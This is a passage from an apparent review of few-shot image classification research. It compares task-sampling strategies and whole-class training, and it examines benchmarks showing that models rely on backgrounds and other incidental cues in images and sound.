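$$w = \frac{p(\text{difficulty})}{q(\text{difficulty})}$$

where $q$ is the bell curve and $p$ is the distribution that the researchers want. They compared four choices of $p$:

- Hard sampling spreads the weight evenly between $\mu$ and $\mu + 2.58\sigma$ and ignores every easier task.
- Easy sampling does the same between $\mu - 2.58\sigma$ and $\mu$.
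- Curriculum sampling uses a bell curve whose centre moves from the easy end to the hard end during training.
- Uniform-difficulty sampling spreads the weight evenly over the whole range.

Drawing classes uniformly produces mostly tasks of average difficulty. Uniform-difficulty sampling gives a task two standard deviations easier or harder than the mean 7.4 times the weight of an average task. The table shows 5-way accuracy for Prototypical Networks with cosine distance, where the margins are 0.5 to 0.8 points.

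| Dataset, backbone and shots | Random | Easy | Hard | Curriculum | Uniform difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 4 layers, 1-shot | 50.0% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 49.4% | 50.1% |
| miniImageNet, 4 layers, 5-shot | 61.6% | 65.2% | 66.5% | 64.1% | 66.3% |
| miniImageNet, 12 layers, 1-shot | 52.9% | 53.4% | 52.7% | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| miniImageNet, 12 layers, 5-shot | 62.1% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 65.9% | 70.9% |
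| tieredImageNet, 12 layers, 1-shot | 60.0% | 60.0% | 55.4% | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| tieredImageNet, 12 layers, 5-shot | 72.8% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 78.4% |

The full set of 24 comparisons includes other methods as well. Uniform-difficulty sampling was best or statistically tied for best in 19 of them, random sampling in 10, curriculum sampling in 9, and easy and hard sampling in 4 each.

Hard sampling did badly in that count, but its results depended on the number of labelled images per class. It beat random sampling by 3 to 8 points with five images per class (5-shot), but never with one (1-shot), where it scored almost 5 points below random sampling on tieredImageNet. The other methods behaved similarly. Hard sampling beat easy sampling in nine of the twelve 5-shot comparisons but only one of the twelve 1-shot comparisons.

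The largest gains were over weak baselines. On miniImageNet, the 12-layer Prototypical Network with random sampling scored 62.1% on 5-shot tasks, far below the 75.6% that Liu and colleagues list for a network of the same depth. When Arnold and colleagues added uniform-difficulty sampling to FEAT, a stronger method, accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points.

The researchers also took models trained on miniImageNet and tested them on other kinds of image. In 5-shot tasks with CUB birds, uniform-difficulty sampling raised a Prototypical Network's accuracy from 49.8% to 56.3%. The network might have learned finer distinctions, but the benefit wasn't limited to closely related classes. The same sampling raised a smaller network's accuracy at recognising textures from 38.4% to 43.3%.

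### Why hard tasks alone don't win

Misleading photographs could explain the difference between one and five shots. A task can have a high loss because its classes are similar, or because a support image is misleading, like the boat in the dry shed. With one labelled image per class, a single misleading photograph can cause a high loss, and the model may learn nothing useful from the task. With five, the effect of misleading photographs partly averages out, so a high loss is more likely to come from similar classes. This is a guess, because Arnold and colleagues didn't separate the two causes. It would also help explain why Liu and colleagues' sampler worked in 1-shot tasks. The sampler scores pairs of classes over many tasks, with new photographs each time, so one misleading photograph has little lasting effect.

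Hard sampling also makes less use of the data, because it ignores half of the tasks and gives a few of the others very large weights. Arnold and colleagues measure this loss with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. Calculated from the bell curve, a batch of 16 tasks is equivalent to about six equally weighted tasks under uniform-difficulty sampling and about three under hard sampling. This may partly explain why hard sampling does worse than uniform-difficulty sampling. It can't explain why hard sampling does worse than easy sampling in 1-shot tasks, because easy sampling has an equally small effective sample size.

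Experiments on variety suggest that small batches reduce accuracy more than repeated classes do. In *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning*, a Prototypical Network scored 49.3% on miniImageNet with ordinary random sampling, but 40.6% with only one task per update. Filling each batch with more tasks from the same classes brought accuracy back up to 47.1%. Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap and report that longer training didn't close it. Variety did matter at the extreme, as a network trained on the same five classes throughout scored only 37.5%.

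The mismatch between hard training tasks and random test tasks is a less convincing explanation. The 5-shot tests also used random tasks, and on those, hard sampling usually beat easy sampling and often beat random sampling. The mismatch must still hurt somewhat, because a model that trains only on the harder half of tasks gets no practice on the easier half.

Mixing in random tasks doesn't always make hard ones useful either. Kumar and colleagues filled half of each batch with the hardest tasks from training so far and the other half with random tasks, but saw no significant overall improvement. In the larger comparison in *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning*, the same approach beat random sampling in only 3 of 42 cases. The hardest tasks in a pool probably also have the most misleading photographs.

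### Making the classes less alike

Kumar and colleagues also tried the opposite of sibling training, using a sampler that picks even more dissimilar classes than random sampling does. They treated the embeddings of a task's classes as arrows and measured the volume the arrows span, which is large when the arrows point in very different directions and small when some nearly coincide. The sampler favours sets of classes with a large volume.

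If dissimilar classes encourage shortcuts, training on them should make models worse, at least on tests where shortcuts fail. Kumar and colleagues found no general benefit and some harm, using 1,024 random test tasks for every model. In *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning*, a version that chose its tasks before training beat random sampling in 8 of 42 cases. When it did worse, the difference was often only a point or two. Since the test tasks were random, a model that relied on overall colour would still have done well on most of them. Small differences are therefore compatible with a large effect on sibling tasks.

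The most consistent sampler in that comparison is a small network that learns how to weight tasks from three measurements: how varied the features in a task are, how tightly each class clusters, and how much the model updates from the support images differ from those from the query images. It therefore doesn't simply favor hard tasks. It beat random sampling in all 42 cases, though once by less than 0.1 points. The paper mentions the danger of backgrounds. Zebras on grassland and fish in water differ in many useful features, but a model may also learn to rely on the grass and the water.

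### Similarity to the test tasks

In *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) separate task variety from similarity to the test more clearly. They simulated earthquake ground movements under 243 combinations of settings and added real background noise. Each combination was one task, in which a model had to decide whether a five-second recording contained a signal. They grouped the tasks by how similarly networks represented them, then compared random sampling with giving every group equal weight.

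The more diverse scheme lowered accuracy on simulated test tasks but raised it on recordings of real earthquakes. It had made the training tasks less like the test in the first case and more like it in the second. Myren and colleagues conclude that similarity between training and test tasks matters more than diversity itself. The evidence is thin, since it comes from only two test collections, and it doesn't directly concern photographs. But it supports Agarwal and Singh's other hypothesis, that training works best when its tasks resemble the test.

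Liu and colleagues' sampler raised accuracy even though it made training less like the random test tasks. More practice with confusable classes can explain that gain, but similarity to the test can't.

### Classifying all the base classes at once

Training a network to classify images into all the base classes at once also trains it to distinguish every pair of sibling classes, without any special sampling. *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used this method instead of episodes, then removed the network's final layer, froze the rest and fitted a linear classifier to the support set of each test task.

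In whole-class training, every other base class is a possible wrong answer for every image. With Agarwal and Singh's pool of 150 classes, the wrong answers for each image would always include nine sibling classes. In their random 5-way tasks, only 22% of query images have even one sibling among the wrong answers. If the main weakness of random tasks is that siblings rarely appear together, whole-class training should largely fix it.

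The table compares this approach with MetaOptNet, one of the strongest episodic methods of the time, using 12-layer backbones. FC100 consists of small photographs and, like tieredImageNet, takes its training and test classes from different broad categories.

| Dataset | MetaOptNet, 1-shot | Whole-class, 1-shot | MetaOptNet, 5-shot | Whole-class, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 62.6 ± 0.6 | 62.0 ± 0.6 | 78.6 ± 0.5 | 79.6 ± 0.4 |
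| CIFAR-FS | 72.6 ± 0.7 | 71.5 ± 0.8 | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 86.0 ± 0.5 |
| tieredImageNet | 66.0 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 0.7 | 81.6 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 0.6 |
| FC100 | 41.1 ± 0.6 | 42.6 ± 0.7 | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 59.1 ± 0.6 |

Whole-class training did about as well as MetaOptNet on 1-shot tasks from the first two datasets and better in every other comparison. This is some evidence against the principle that training and test conditions must match, since the network was never trained on small tasks.

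It isn't clear how much of this success comes from the training. On miniImageNet 5-shot tasks, the same kind of backbone scored 70.0% with a nearest-neighbour classifier and 78.3% with a linear one. An episodic Prototypical Network scored 75.6%, which is higher than the nearest-neighbour result, so part of the advantage comes from how the model uses the five labelled images.

Tian and colleagues ran one experiment that isolates competition between classes. They gave a shared backbone a separate output layer for each category instead of a single classifier for all of them. Accuracy on miniImageNet 1-shot tasks was 58.5 ± 0.8% with the separate layers and 62.0 ± 0.6% with the single classifier, so making all the classes compete added about 3.5 points. The experiment doesn't show how many of those points come from competition between sibling classes.

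Class labels aren't essential, however. Tian and colleagues also trained 50-layer networks without labels, using two contrastive methods. The better method scored 56.1% in 1-shot tasks and 73.9% in 5-shot tasks, compared with 57.6% and 73.8% for training with labels.

They then trained on ImageNet alone and tested on the ten datasets of Meta-Dataset. Their model beat the best earlier results on nine of them, including birds (77.7% against 68.7%) and fungi (47.1% against 40.0%). On aircraft, it scored 63.1% against 68.7%. The better aircraft result also came from a network with whole-class training, but Triantafillou and colleagues then adjusted its weights to each support set. The gap is therefore not evidence for training on episodes, and it may come from freezing the backbone.

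Training on every sibling pair doesn't make sibling tasks easy, however. Bennequin and colleagues' backbone had whole-class training, and its accuracy still fell by about 20 points from the coarsest tasks to the most fine-grained.

A newer comparison finds a smaller difference between the two approaches. In *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network both ways and tested it on 5-way 1-shot tasks.

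| Dataset and training | Correct labels | 15% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, whole-class | 94.5% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Omniglot, MAML | 94.5% | 91.6% | 80.7% |
| miniImageNet, whole-class | 47.0% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| miniImageNet, MAML | 46.8% | 41.6% | 37.5% |

MAML and whole-class training perform equally well when the training labels are correct, but MAML performs much better when labels are wrong. Guan and colleagues measured how stable each layer was during training and found that wrong labels disturbed every layer of the whole-class network, but mainly the last layer of the MAML network.

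Guan and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because whole-class training needs more information from the people who label the images. Choosing one of 64 classes takes six bits, while choosing one of five takes about 2.3. This difference matters if somebody labels small tasks separately. But in the standard benchmarks, the labels for all the base classes already exist, and random tasks just use a few of those classes at a time.

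### Learning a rule instead of particular shapes

Episodes may have an advantage that accuracy on photographs doesn't reveal. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* had a network classify pictures of two shapes as same or different. The task had ten versions with different kinds of shape, such as regular polygons, irregular polygons or arrows. A rule about particular angles or outlines might work for one version, but only comparing the two shapes works for all ten.

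The researchers trained networks with two, four and six convolutional layers on the same pictures, either in the ordinary way or with MAML. With ordinary training, all three averaged about 50%, which is chance, although the smallest did well on two versions. With MAML, the six-layer network was almost perfect on new pictures of all ten kinds. They then left out one kind at a time during training. Accuracy on the missing kind was about 95% or higher in seven cases and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes.

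The paper suggests that MAML favours abstract rules because details of particular shapes rarely carry over from the support images to the query images. One weakness of the comparison is that the MAML network could adapt to a few labelled examples of each kind of shape before its test, while the ordinary networks could not. The ordinary networks also mostly failed on familiar kinds of shape, so they may have failed to learn the task rather than learned a shortcut.

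The training tasks had also been built so that cues tied to one kind of shape failed in the others. Random tasks with photographs don't stop a classifier from relying on overall colour, because colour helps in most of them. The study therefore supports varying which cues work from one training task to the next, which is a different remedy from making the classes more alike.

### What accuracy on random tasks can show

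Most of the gains from better sampling were measured on random test tasks, where telling sibling classes apart has little effect on the score. In Agarwal and Singh's pool, a model that always separates unrelated classes but can only guess among siblings would score about 89% on random 5-way tasks and 20% on sibling tasks. If it learned to tell all siblings apart, it would gain 11 points on the random tasks and 80 on the sibling tasks. By that ratio, the 1.4 points that MAML gained from Liu and colleagues' sampler could correspond to a gain of ten points on sibling tasks.

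The gains could equally occur without models relying any less on superficial cues. A model can gain 1.4 points by using colour or background more efficiently, because those cues are as helpful in random test tasks as in random training tasks. Separate results for similar classes, such as those Zhou and colleagues report, make the test more sensitive to fine distinctions, but a model could still tell huskies from malamutes by the ground if the huskies were pictured in snow and the malamutes on lawns. The sampling studies compared models' accuracy on unaltered images, so they can't show which cues produced the correct answers.

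## Do few-shot models rely on backgrounds and other incidental cues?

Tests show that few-shot models rely on backgrounds and other incidental cues. In these tests, researchers change a cue and leave the classes alone. Replacing the sea behind a boat doesn't make the boat more like a television, so a fall in accuracy can't come from the classes being more alike. The effect on accuracy ranges from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points, and the largest published falls exaggerate it. The tests provide much less evidence about whether easy training tasks cause the reliance.

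### Cropping out the background

The simplest change is to remove the background. In *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021) cropped each photograph in a small part of miniImageNet to a hand-drawn box around the main object. They used 27 base classes with 100 photographs each and the usual 20 novel classes with 40 each. They trained a Prototypical Network and a whole-class classifier on the original photographs, the crops, or a random mix of the two. The table shows accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks.

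| Model | Training images | Original test images | Cropped test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Network | original | 52.7% | 56.8% |
| Prototypical Network | crops | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| Prototypical Network | mix | 59.2% | 65.0% |
| Whole-class classifier | original | 62.7% | 66.8% |
| Whole-class classifier | crops | 60.9% | 68.7% |
| Whole-class classifier | mix | 62.9% | 69.0% |

After training on the original photographs, both models did about four points better when the test images had no background. Earlier researchers had found that backgrounds help in ordinary classification, where the same classes appear in training and testing. Luo and colleagues suggest that a link between an object and its background, such as birds and branches, holds for the training classes but misleads a model when the classes are new.

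Cropping enlarges the object as well as removing background, so the larger size may account for some of the four points. An ant fills about a quarter of the picture on average, so cropping roughly doubles its width and height. Painting over the background while keeping the object the same size would have separated the two effects.

Training on crops also helped on cropped tests, raising the Prototypical Network's accuracy from 56.8% to 61.2%. Luo and colleagues conclude that backgrounds had served as a shortcut during training. A mismatch between training and test images could produce the same gap, although they argue against this because all their models trained with random close-ups of the images. A mismatch also can't explain why the mix gave the best result on crops, since only half of its images were crops. But the mix also raised the Prototypical Network's accuracy on the original photographs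 by 6.5 points, so it may have helped mainly by adding variety to a training set of just 2,700 images.

Another comparison, using the full miniImageNet training set, shows that a network can learn good object features and still rely on the surroundings. On the original test photographs, a contrastive network scored 78.1% and the whole-class classifier 80.2%. On crops, the contrastive network scored 85.1% and the classifier 82.9%. The contrastive network was better at telling the objects apart but lost more accuracy to their surroundings, so choosing by accuracy on the original photographs would have favored the classifier despite its weaker object features.

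Luo and colleagues also wrote a program that searches a class's support images for a shared part, then gives that part more weight when classifying queries. This raised the network's accuracy from 82.8% to 85.2%, about halfway to the 87.4% it reached with hand-drawn crops. The program doesn't retrain the network, so the embeddings must already have contained useful object features that the rest of the picture had outweighed. Model A had the same problem when it mistook the boat in the shed for a television.

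### Matching and mismatched contexts

A background can mislead a model by resembling another class's background, or it can just clutter the picture. Cropping removes both problems at once. In *MetaCoCo*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the backgrounds and varied whether they matched between a class's support and query images. They searched the web for combinations such as "dog on grass" and collected 175,637 photographs of 100 classes in 155 contexts. They then tested eight few-shot methods on tasks with matching contexts and on tasks with different ones.

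Accuracy was higher when the contexts matched. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models use the context to recognise the class.

However, many of the contexts aren't backgrounds. They include colours, materials, activities such as flying or sleeping, and, for buses, "double decker". A flying bird has a different outline from a sitting one, so matching the contexts would help even a model that looks only at the bird. The mismatched tasks may also be less misleading than they sound, because a query image's context must differ from that of its class's support images but needn't match that of any other class in the task. If the support images show dogs on grass, a query image of a dog on snow is much harder to classify when they also show foxes on snow than when nothing else in the task is on snow.

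Zhang and colleagues also report that every method did worse on their dataset than on older benchmarks. A Prototypical Network with a 12-layer backbone reached 59.5% in 5-shot tasks. This is weak evidence that the models rely on a shortcut, since photographs from a web search can be harder to classify for many reasons. The comparison between matching and mismatched contexts is more useful because both draw their classes from the same pool.

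### Giving each class a misleading cue

*Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) presents FewSTAB, a program that builds tasks in which an incidental cue points to the wrong class. The program works with existing datasets and doesn't need people to label the cues.

First, an image-captioning model describes every test photograph, and the program extracts the nouns and adjectives from the captions. A word counts as a spurious attribute of a class if it appears in the captions of some but not all of the class's photographs. The program then draws five classes at random and picks one spurious attribute for each, such as "blue" for vases and "green" for bowls. For the support set, it chooses blue vases whose captions don't mention green, and green bowls whose captions don't mention blue. For the query set, it looks for vases that aren't blue but have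 another class's attribute, such as green vases. If a model has learned from the support set that blue means vase and green means bowl, it will classify a green vase as a bowl.

A model could still recognise the green vase by a third cue, such as a table. The program therefore gives priority to query photographs whose captions mention few of the class's other common attributes.

Zheng and colleagues measure the accuracy of the worst class in each task and average it over 3,000 tasks:

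$$\text{worst-class accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{c} M_c(t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $M_c(t)$ is the accuracy on the queries of class $c$ in task $t$. If the five classes of a task score 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 40%, the average accuracy is 74% but the worst-class accuracy is 40%. With 15 queries per class, random guessing would give a worst-class accuracy of about 9%, because at least one of the five classes nearly always falls below the expected 20% by chance.

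The table shows results for 5-shot Prototypical Networks trained on random tasks. For the third column of figures, the program chose the query images by its usual rules but drew the support images at random.

| Dataset | Average accuracy, random tasks | Worst class, random tasks | Worst class, chosen queries only | Worst class, full FewSTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet | 82.9% | 62.5% | 44.2% | 31.0% |
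| miniImageNet | 74.5% | 52.0% | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| CUB | 90.1% | 75.7% | 67.1% | 60.1% |

On tieredImageNet, worst-class accuracy falls from 62.5% to 31.0%. Judging by the control in the third column, the cues in the support set don't explain the whole fall.

But 18.3 of the 31.6 points are lost even when the support images are random and no longer link each class to a particular attribute, so the chosen queries are difficult in themselves. In one task, most of the malamute queries also show a bicycle, which would be distracting in any task. Photographs without the usual attributes of their class may also be poor examples of it. Some of the 18.3 points could still come from shortcuts, because random support images often show the typical surroundings of their class, which the chosen queries tend to lack.

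The remaining difference, between the last two columns, is the best estimate of how much the chosen cues in the support set mislead the model. It is 13.3 points on tieredImageNet, 11.3 on miniImageNet and 7.1 on CUB. These effects are substantial, but each is less than 60% of the headline fall.

Another comparison suggests that misleading cues matter. On tieredImageNet, worst-class accuracy fell by 13 points when the query images lacked the attribute of their own class, and by 29 points when they also had the attribute of another class. If a classifier ignored these attributes, its accuracy should not have depended on which ones the queries had, apart from the effect of the extra clutter.

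### Birds, captions and rankings

If training on dissimilar classes encourages shortcuts, a network trained only on birds should lose less accuracy when cues are misleading. Worst-class accuracy does fall least on CUB, the bird dataset, by 15.6 points compared with 31.6 on tieredImageNet. This fits the hypothesis, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to support it.

The captioning model found only 159 different attributes in the CUB test images, compared with 2,532 in tieredImageNet, so the program had far fewer cues to work with. It also had fewer photographs to choose from, since CUB has about 60 test images per species and tieredImageNet has nearly 1,300 per class. Finding 15 really misleading photographs of a mallard among 60 is much harder than finding 15 of a malamute among 1,300.

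The comparison also depends on whether the increase in error is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting error. On CUB, the error rate for the worst class rises from 24.3% to 39.9%, a relative increase of 64%. On miniImageNet, it rises from 48.0% to 67.9%, which is more percentage points but a relative increase of only 41%. In relative terms, the change affects the network trained on birds more than the one trained on assorted objects.

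The captions are another weakness. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with a second captioning model, and on the ImageNet datasets each model found only about a third of the attributes that the other found. The method can also count parts of the object as spurious attributes. For example, "beak" meets the definition if the captions mention it for only some birds of a species. Zheng and colleagues noticed this problem with the second model, which produced 11 additional attributes for CUB that refer to birds or their parts.

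The ranking of ten few-shot methods was almost the same with either captioning model, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence that FewSTAB is robust. But the ranking also barely differs from the one on random tasks. In the 5-shot setting, the rank correlation between worst-class accuracy on FewSTAB tasks and on random tasks is 0.95 for miniImageNet, 0.90 for tieredImageNet and 0.94 for CUB, where 1 would mean the same order. A test that mostly measured general ability would also produce stable rankings, so the stability doesn't show that FewSTAB measures reliance on particular attributes.

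The gaps between methods changed more than their ranking did. On tieredImageNet, seven of the ten methods had worst-class accuracies between 57.2% and 64.2% on random tasks, but between 29.5% and 31.2% on FewSTAB tasks. Choosing whichever of the seven did best on random tasks would therefore give almost no protection against misleading cues.

Interventional few-shot learning, a 2020 method that tries to correct statistically for the effect of context on a classifier, has had mixed results. When Zheng and colleagues added it to four other methods, 5-shot worst-class accuracy rose by one to three points for three of them and did not change for the fourth. Zhang and colleagues tried the same four combinations on MetaCoCo, where 5-shot accuracy rose by one point for one method and fell slightly for the others.

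### Swapping backgrounds in sound

It's hard to change the background of a photograph without changing anything else. It's easier with sound, because researchers can record an event and its background separately and then mix them. *SpurAudio*, from May 2026, uses such mixes to create the most controlled of these tests, though its results may not carry over fully to images.

The researchers mixed each of 38 kinds of sound, such as a crow or a cough, with four unrelated backgrounds. They made the backgrounds 8 decibels quieter than the main sound, so that both could be heard. After checking the mixtures by ear, they kept 16,378. They used eight of the kinds of sound only for testing. In matched tasks, the support and query recordings of a class share the same backgrounds. In swapped tasks, the backgrounds change between support and query recordings and may also occur with other classes. A model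 that has linked rain with crows may then have to classify a recording of a pig with rain in the background.

The researchers tested small networks they had trained on their own data, as well as large audio models with frozen weights. The table shows 5-shot accuracy for five large models with two ways of classifying their embeddings. CLAP, the first model, learned from sounds paired with written descriptions.

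| Encoder | Prototypes, matched | Prototypes, swapped | Label propagation, matched | Label propagation, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 95.3% | 87.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| AudioMAE | 93.1% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| AST | 95.9% | 87.4% | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.7% | 85.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 50.8% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 36.6% |

With CLAP and the prototype rule of Prototypical Networks, swapping the backgrounds raises the error rate by 8.3 points, from 4.7% to 13.0%. With label propagation on the same embeddings, the error rate rises by only 1.7 points.

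A third kind of task, in which the queries had no background, helps to explain the fall in accuracy. Removing the background should make the main sound easier to hear, but accuracy was still lower than in the matched tasks, though higher than in the swapped ones. A matching background therefore helped the classifiers more than silence did. Part of this difference may arise because the support recordings still had backgrounds, so the silent queries didn't match them.

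### Why the classifier on top matters

The prototype rule classifies each query separately, while label propagation classifies them all together. It links recordings with similar embeddings, labeled or not, then spreads the support set's labels along these links.

An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for the background and the second for the event. The support coughs are at (0, 0) and the support sneezes at (6, 4). Four cough queries with different backgrounds are at (0, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0). The last query is at squared distance 36 from the cough prototype and 16 from the sneeze prototype, so the prototype rule misclassifies it as a sneeze. But each query is at a squared distance of only 4 from the next, so label propagation can pass the cough label from the support set through the other queries to the last one.

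The embedding in this example contains enough information to recognise every cough. The same must be largely true of CLAP's embedding, because label propagation gets 95.7% of the swapped queries right without changing the encoder. The prototype rule's 8.3-point fall therefore comes mostly from how it weighs the features, not from features that CLAP lacks.

However, label propagation needs many queries at once. Each of these tasks has 50, with exactly ten from every class, whereas a bird recorder in a forest may have to identify one call at a time. The method also needs an encoder that groups the sounds well. With Wav2Vec 2.0, which gives only about 50% accuracy even on matched tasks, label propagation loses 11.1 points and the prototype rule loses 11.6.

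*SpurAudio* gives a different explanation, based on the length of the embedding vector. In small networks, adding a background made these vectors much shorter but hardly changed their direction. For a Prototypical Network, the average length fell from 83 to 59, while the similarity in direction to the clean sound fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. Classifiers that compare only directions should therefore be less affected by backgrounds than those that measure distances.

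This explanation fits some of the results for the smallest network, where Baseline++, which compares directions, lost 6.0 points in 5-shot tasks and Prototypical Networks lost 10.8. It fits the large encoders poorly, since with CLAP the losses were 8.7 and 8.3 points respectively. Shorter arrows alone also can't explain the difference between the matched and swapped tasks, because the measurements compare sounds with and without a background, while both kinds of task have backgrounds.

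### Does every method suffer?

One of the paper's main conclusions is that every few-shot method loses accuracy when backgrounds change, whatever the network size or number of labelled examples. The paper's 1-shot results for the smallest network contradict this. MAML scored 52.1% on matched tasks and 53.7% on swapped ones. LaplacianShot and PADDLE, which also use the queries as a group, scored 0.4 and 0.1 points higher on swapped tasks.

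None of these three differences is large enough to show that swapping the backgrounds helps. MAML's two scores, for example, have margins of error of 2.4 and 1.5 points. The differences do show that the effect can be too small to detect, and several other methods in the same table lost less than two points. Every method did worse on swapped tasks at five shots, and with the large encoders every method also did worse at one shot. It would be accurate to say that methods nearly always do worse on swapped tasks.

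The effect is usually larger with five labelled examples than with one. Averaging reduces whatever varies among the support images of a class and keeps whatever they share, so whether more examples help depends on what those examples have in common.

Five support images per class can protect Model A from its sensitivity to blue if their backgrounds vary, but not if every image in a class has the same background. If all five boats are at sea and all five televisions stand in rooms without any blue, the prototypes, written as (blue score, outline score), are (10, 2) and (0, 0), just as with one image per class. The model still mistakes the boat in the shed, at (0, 2), for a television. If both classes instead appear in front of varied backgrounds with an average blue score of 5, the prototypes are (5, 2) and (5, 0). The squared distances to the boat in the shed are then 25 and 29, so the same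 model correctly answers "boat".

FewSTAB gives all five support images of a class the same attribute, so it is close to the worst case. On tieredImageNet, its effect on Prototypical Networks grows from 12.6 points with one image per class to 31.6 with five. Part of this growth occurs because worst-class accuracy on random 1-shot tasks is only 27.1%, which leaves much less room to fall before it reaches the 9% that random guessing would give.

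### Would sibling tasks remove these cues?

Training on sibling tasks could make a model rely less on backgrounds. Five dog breeds, for example, often appear in similar gardens and living rooms, so the model has to distinguish them mostly by features of the dogs themselves.

But sibling classes can also differ in incidental cues, and a model may be more likely to rely on these than on the cues in random tasks. A boat and a television differ in shape as well as background, so a model has several easy cues to use. For two similar birds, habitat may be the only easy cue. Ducks are often on water and orioles in trees, and a model that can use the water to tell them apart gains little from learning the shape of the bill.

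One FewSTAB task shows how relying on backgrounds could mislead a model. The mallard in the support set is photographed against sand, while the Baltimore oriole in the support set and all the mallard queries are on water. Water is a normal place to find a mallard but an unusual one for an oriole, so linking water with mallards would have helped in most bird tasks.

Sibling tasks should therefore help most when the classes share their surroundings as well as their parent category, which fits Tonmoy's results with sound.

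Removing the background isn't enough to teach fine distinctions either. Luo and colleagues found that training the whole-class classifier on crops instead of original photographs raised its average accuracy on cropped tests but lowered it for all four novel dog classes. The drop was 5.7 points for malamutes, 3.9 for Dalmatians, 3.8 for African hunting dogs and 3.2 for golden retrievers. If backgrounds had been keeping the classifier from learning the features that distinguish dogs, these classes should have gained the most. The evidence is limited, because each class had only 40 test photographs and the random tasks mostly compared dogs with other things.

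None of these four studies varied the difficulty of the training tasks. Luo and colleagues changed the training images, and Zheng and colleagues trained their episodic models only on random tasks. No study compared a model trained on random tasks with one trained on sibling tasks by swapping the cues for both. The studies can therefore show that a model relies on incidental cues, but not that random tasks made it do so.

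Besides Prototypical Networks, Zheng and colleagues tested the whole-class method of Tian and colleagues, which trains a model to distinguish every class from all its siblings throughout training. If models relied on incidental cues mainly because random tasks rarely contain siblings, this method should have clearly reduced the fall in worst-class accuracy under FewSTAB. On tieredImageNet, its accuracy fell from 62.7% to 31.2%, almost exactly the same fall as for Prototypical Networks. The fall was about one point smaller on miniImageNet and nearly four points larger on CUB. This evidence is indirect, and the two methods also classify queries differently, which could hide a benefit of whole-class training.

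The experiment by Luo and colleagues avoids that problem because both models classified queries by the same rule and differed only in training. Cropping the test images helped both models by 4.0 points. But with only 27 base classes, whole-class training offered few closely related classes to learn from.

The large audio models are further evidence that a model can come to rely on backgrounds without training on easy few-shot tasks. CLAP's weights stayed frozen and the prototype rule has nothing to train, so this combination had no few-shot training. It still lost 8.3 points when the backgrounds changed.

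## How much of few-shot accuracy comes from what the model already knew?

Frozen models such as CLAP get all their features, including misleading ones, from training that precedes the few-shot task. That training can also cover the classes in the test. A model that already recognises beagles doesn't need the labelled beagle in the support set, so its score is little evidence of how well it learns from examples. The model may well recognise the beagle by its ears and muzzle, which isn't a shortcut, but it can still succeed without learning anything from the task, as it could with a shortcut.

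### Sorting the images with the labels hidden

Imagine 25 unlabelled photographs, five from each of five novel classes. If a network can sort them into the right five piles by itself, the support labels add only the names of the piles. Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?*, turned this into a test. Their Centroid Network is a Prototypical Network with ordinary meta-training, labels included. At test time, a program hides the support labels and sorts the $n$ support embeddings into $K$ groups by minimising

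$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\,\lVert f_\phi(x_i) - c_k\rVert^2 - \gamma H(p)$$

Here $c_k$ is the centre of group $k$, and $p_{ik}$ is the share of image $i$'s weight given to that group. Every image has a weight of $1/n$ and every group must receive $1/K$ in total, so the groups are equal in size. The entropy $H(p)$ is larger when images divide their weight among several groups, and $\gamma$ controls how much the entropy term counts. The program then matches the groups to the classes to best fit the true labels, and assigns each query to the nearest centre.

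The pairing step uses only a little of the information in the labels. There are 120 ways to match five names to five groups, so choosing one takes about 7 bits. Labelling all 25 images takes about 49 bits, even if the classes are known to be equal in size.

The table shows 5-way 5-shot accuracy.

| Training and test data | Backbone | Prototypical Network | Centroid Network, labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
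| Omniglot | 4 layers | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| miniImageNet | 12 layers | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| tieredImageNet | 12 layers | 84.0% | 75.4% |
| CUB | 4 layers | 75.3% | 66.1% |
| Training on miniImageNet, test on CUB | 4 layers | 62.5% | 47.0% |

On Omniglot, hiding the labels lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, and Huang and colleagues conclude that a network can solve these tasks without learning from the labelled examples. On the next three datasets, accuracy falls by 9 to 11 points, so the labels matter there. Even without them, the Centroid Network keeps between 82% and 86% of the ordinary network's advantage over guessing.

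Sorting works so well because each benchmark always groups images by the same criterion. Omniglot classes are always characters and miniImageNet classes are always kinds of object, so the network can learn during meta-training what counts as a class. Huang and colleagues contrast this with a set of drawings that could be sorted by shape, colour or border style, where nobody could know which was wanted without seeing some labels.

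A network can reach high accuracy with hidden labels without relying on superficial cues. In another test, the network had to sort drawings of 20 to 47 characters from a single alphabet that was absent from its training data. It placed 86.8% of the drawings correctly, compared with 21.7% for sorting by raw pixels. Characters from one alphabet differ only in their strokes, so the network had learned features that were useful for new classes and could apply them without labels from the new alphabet.

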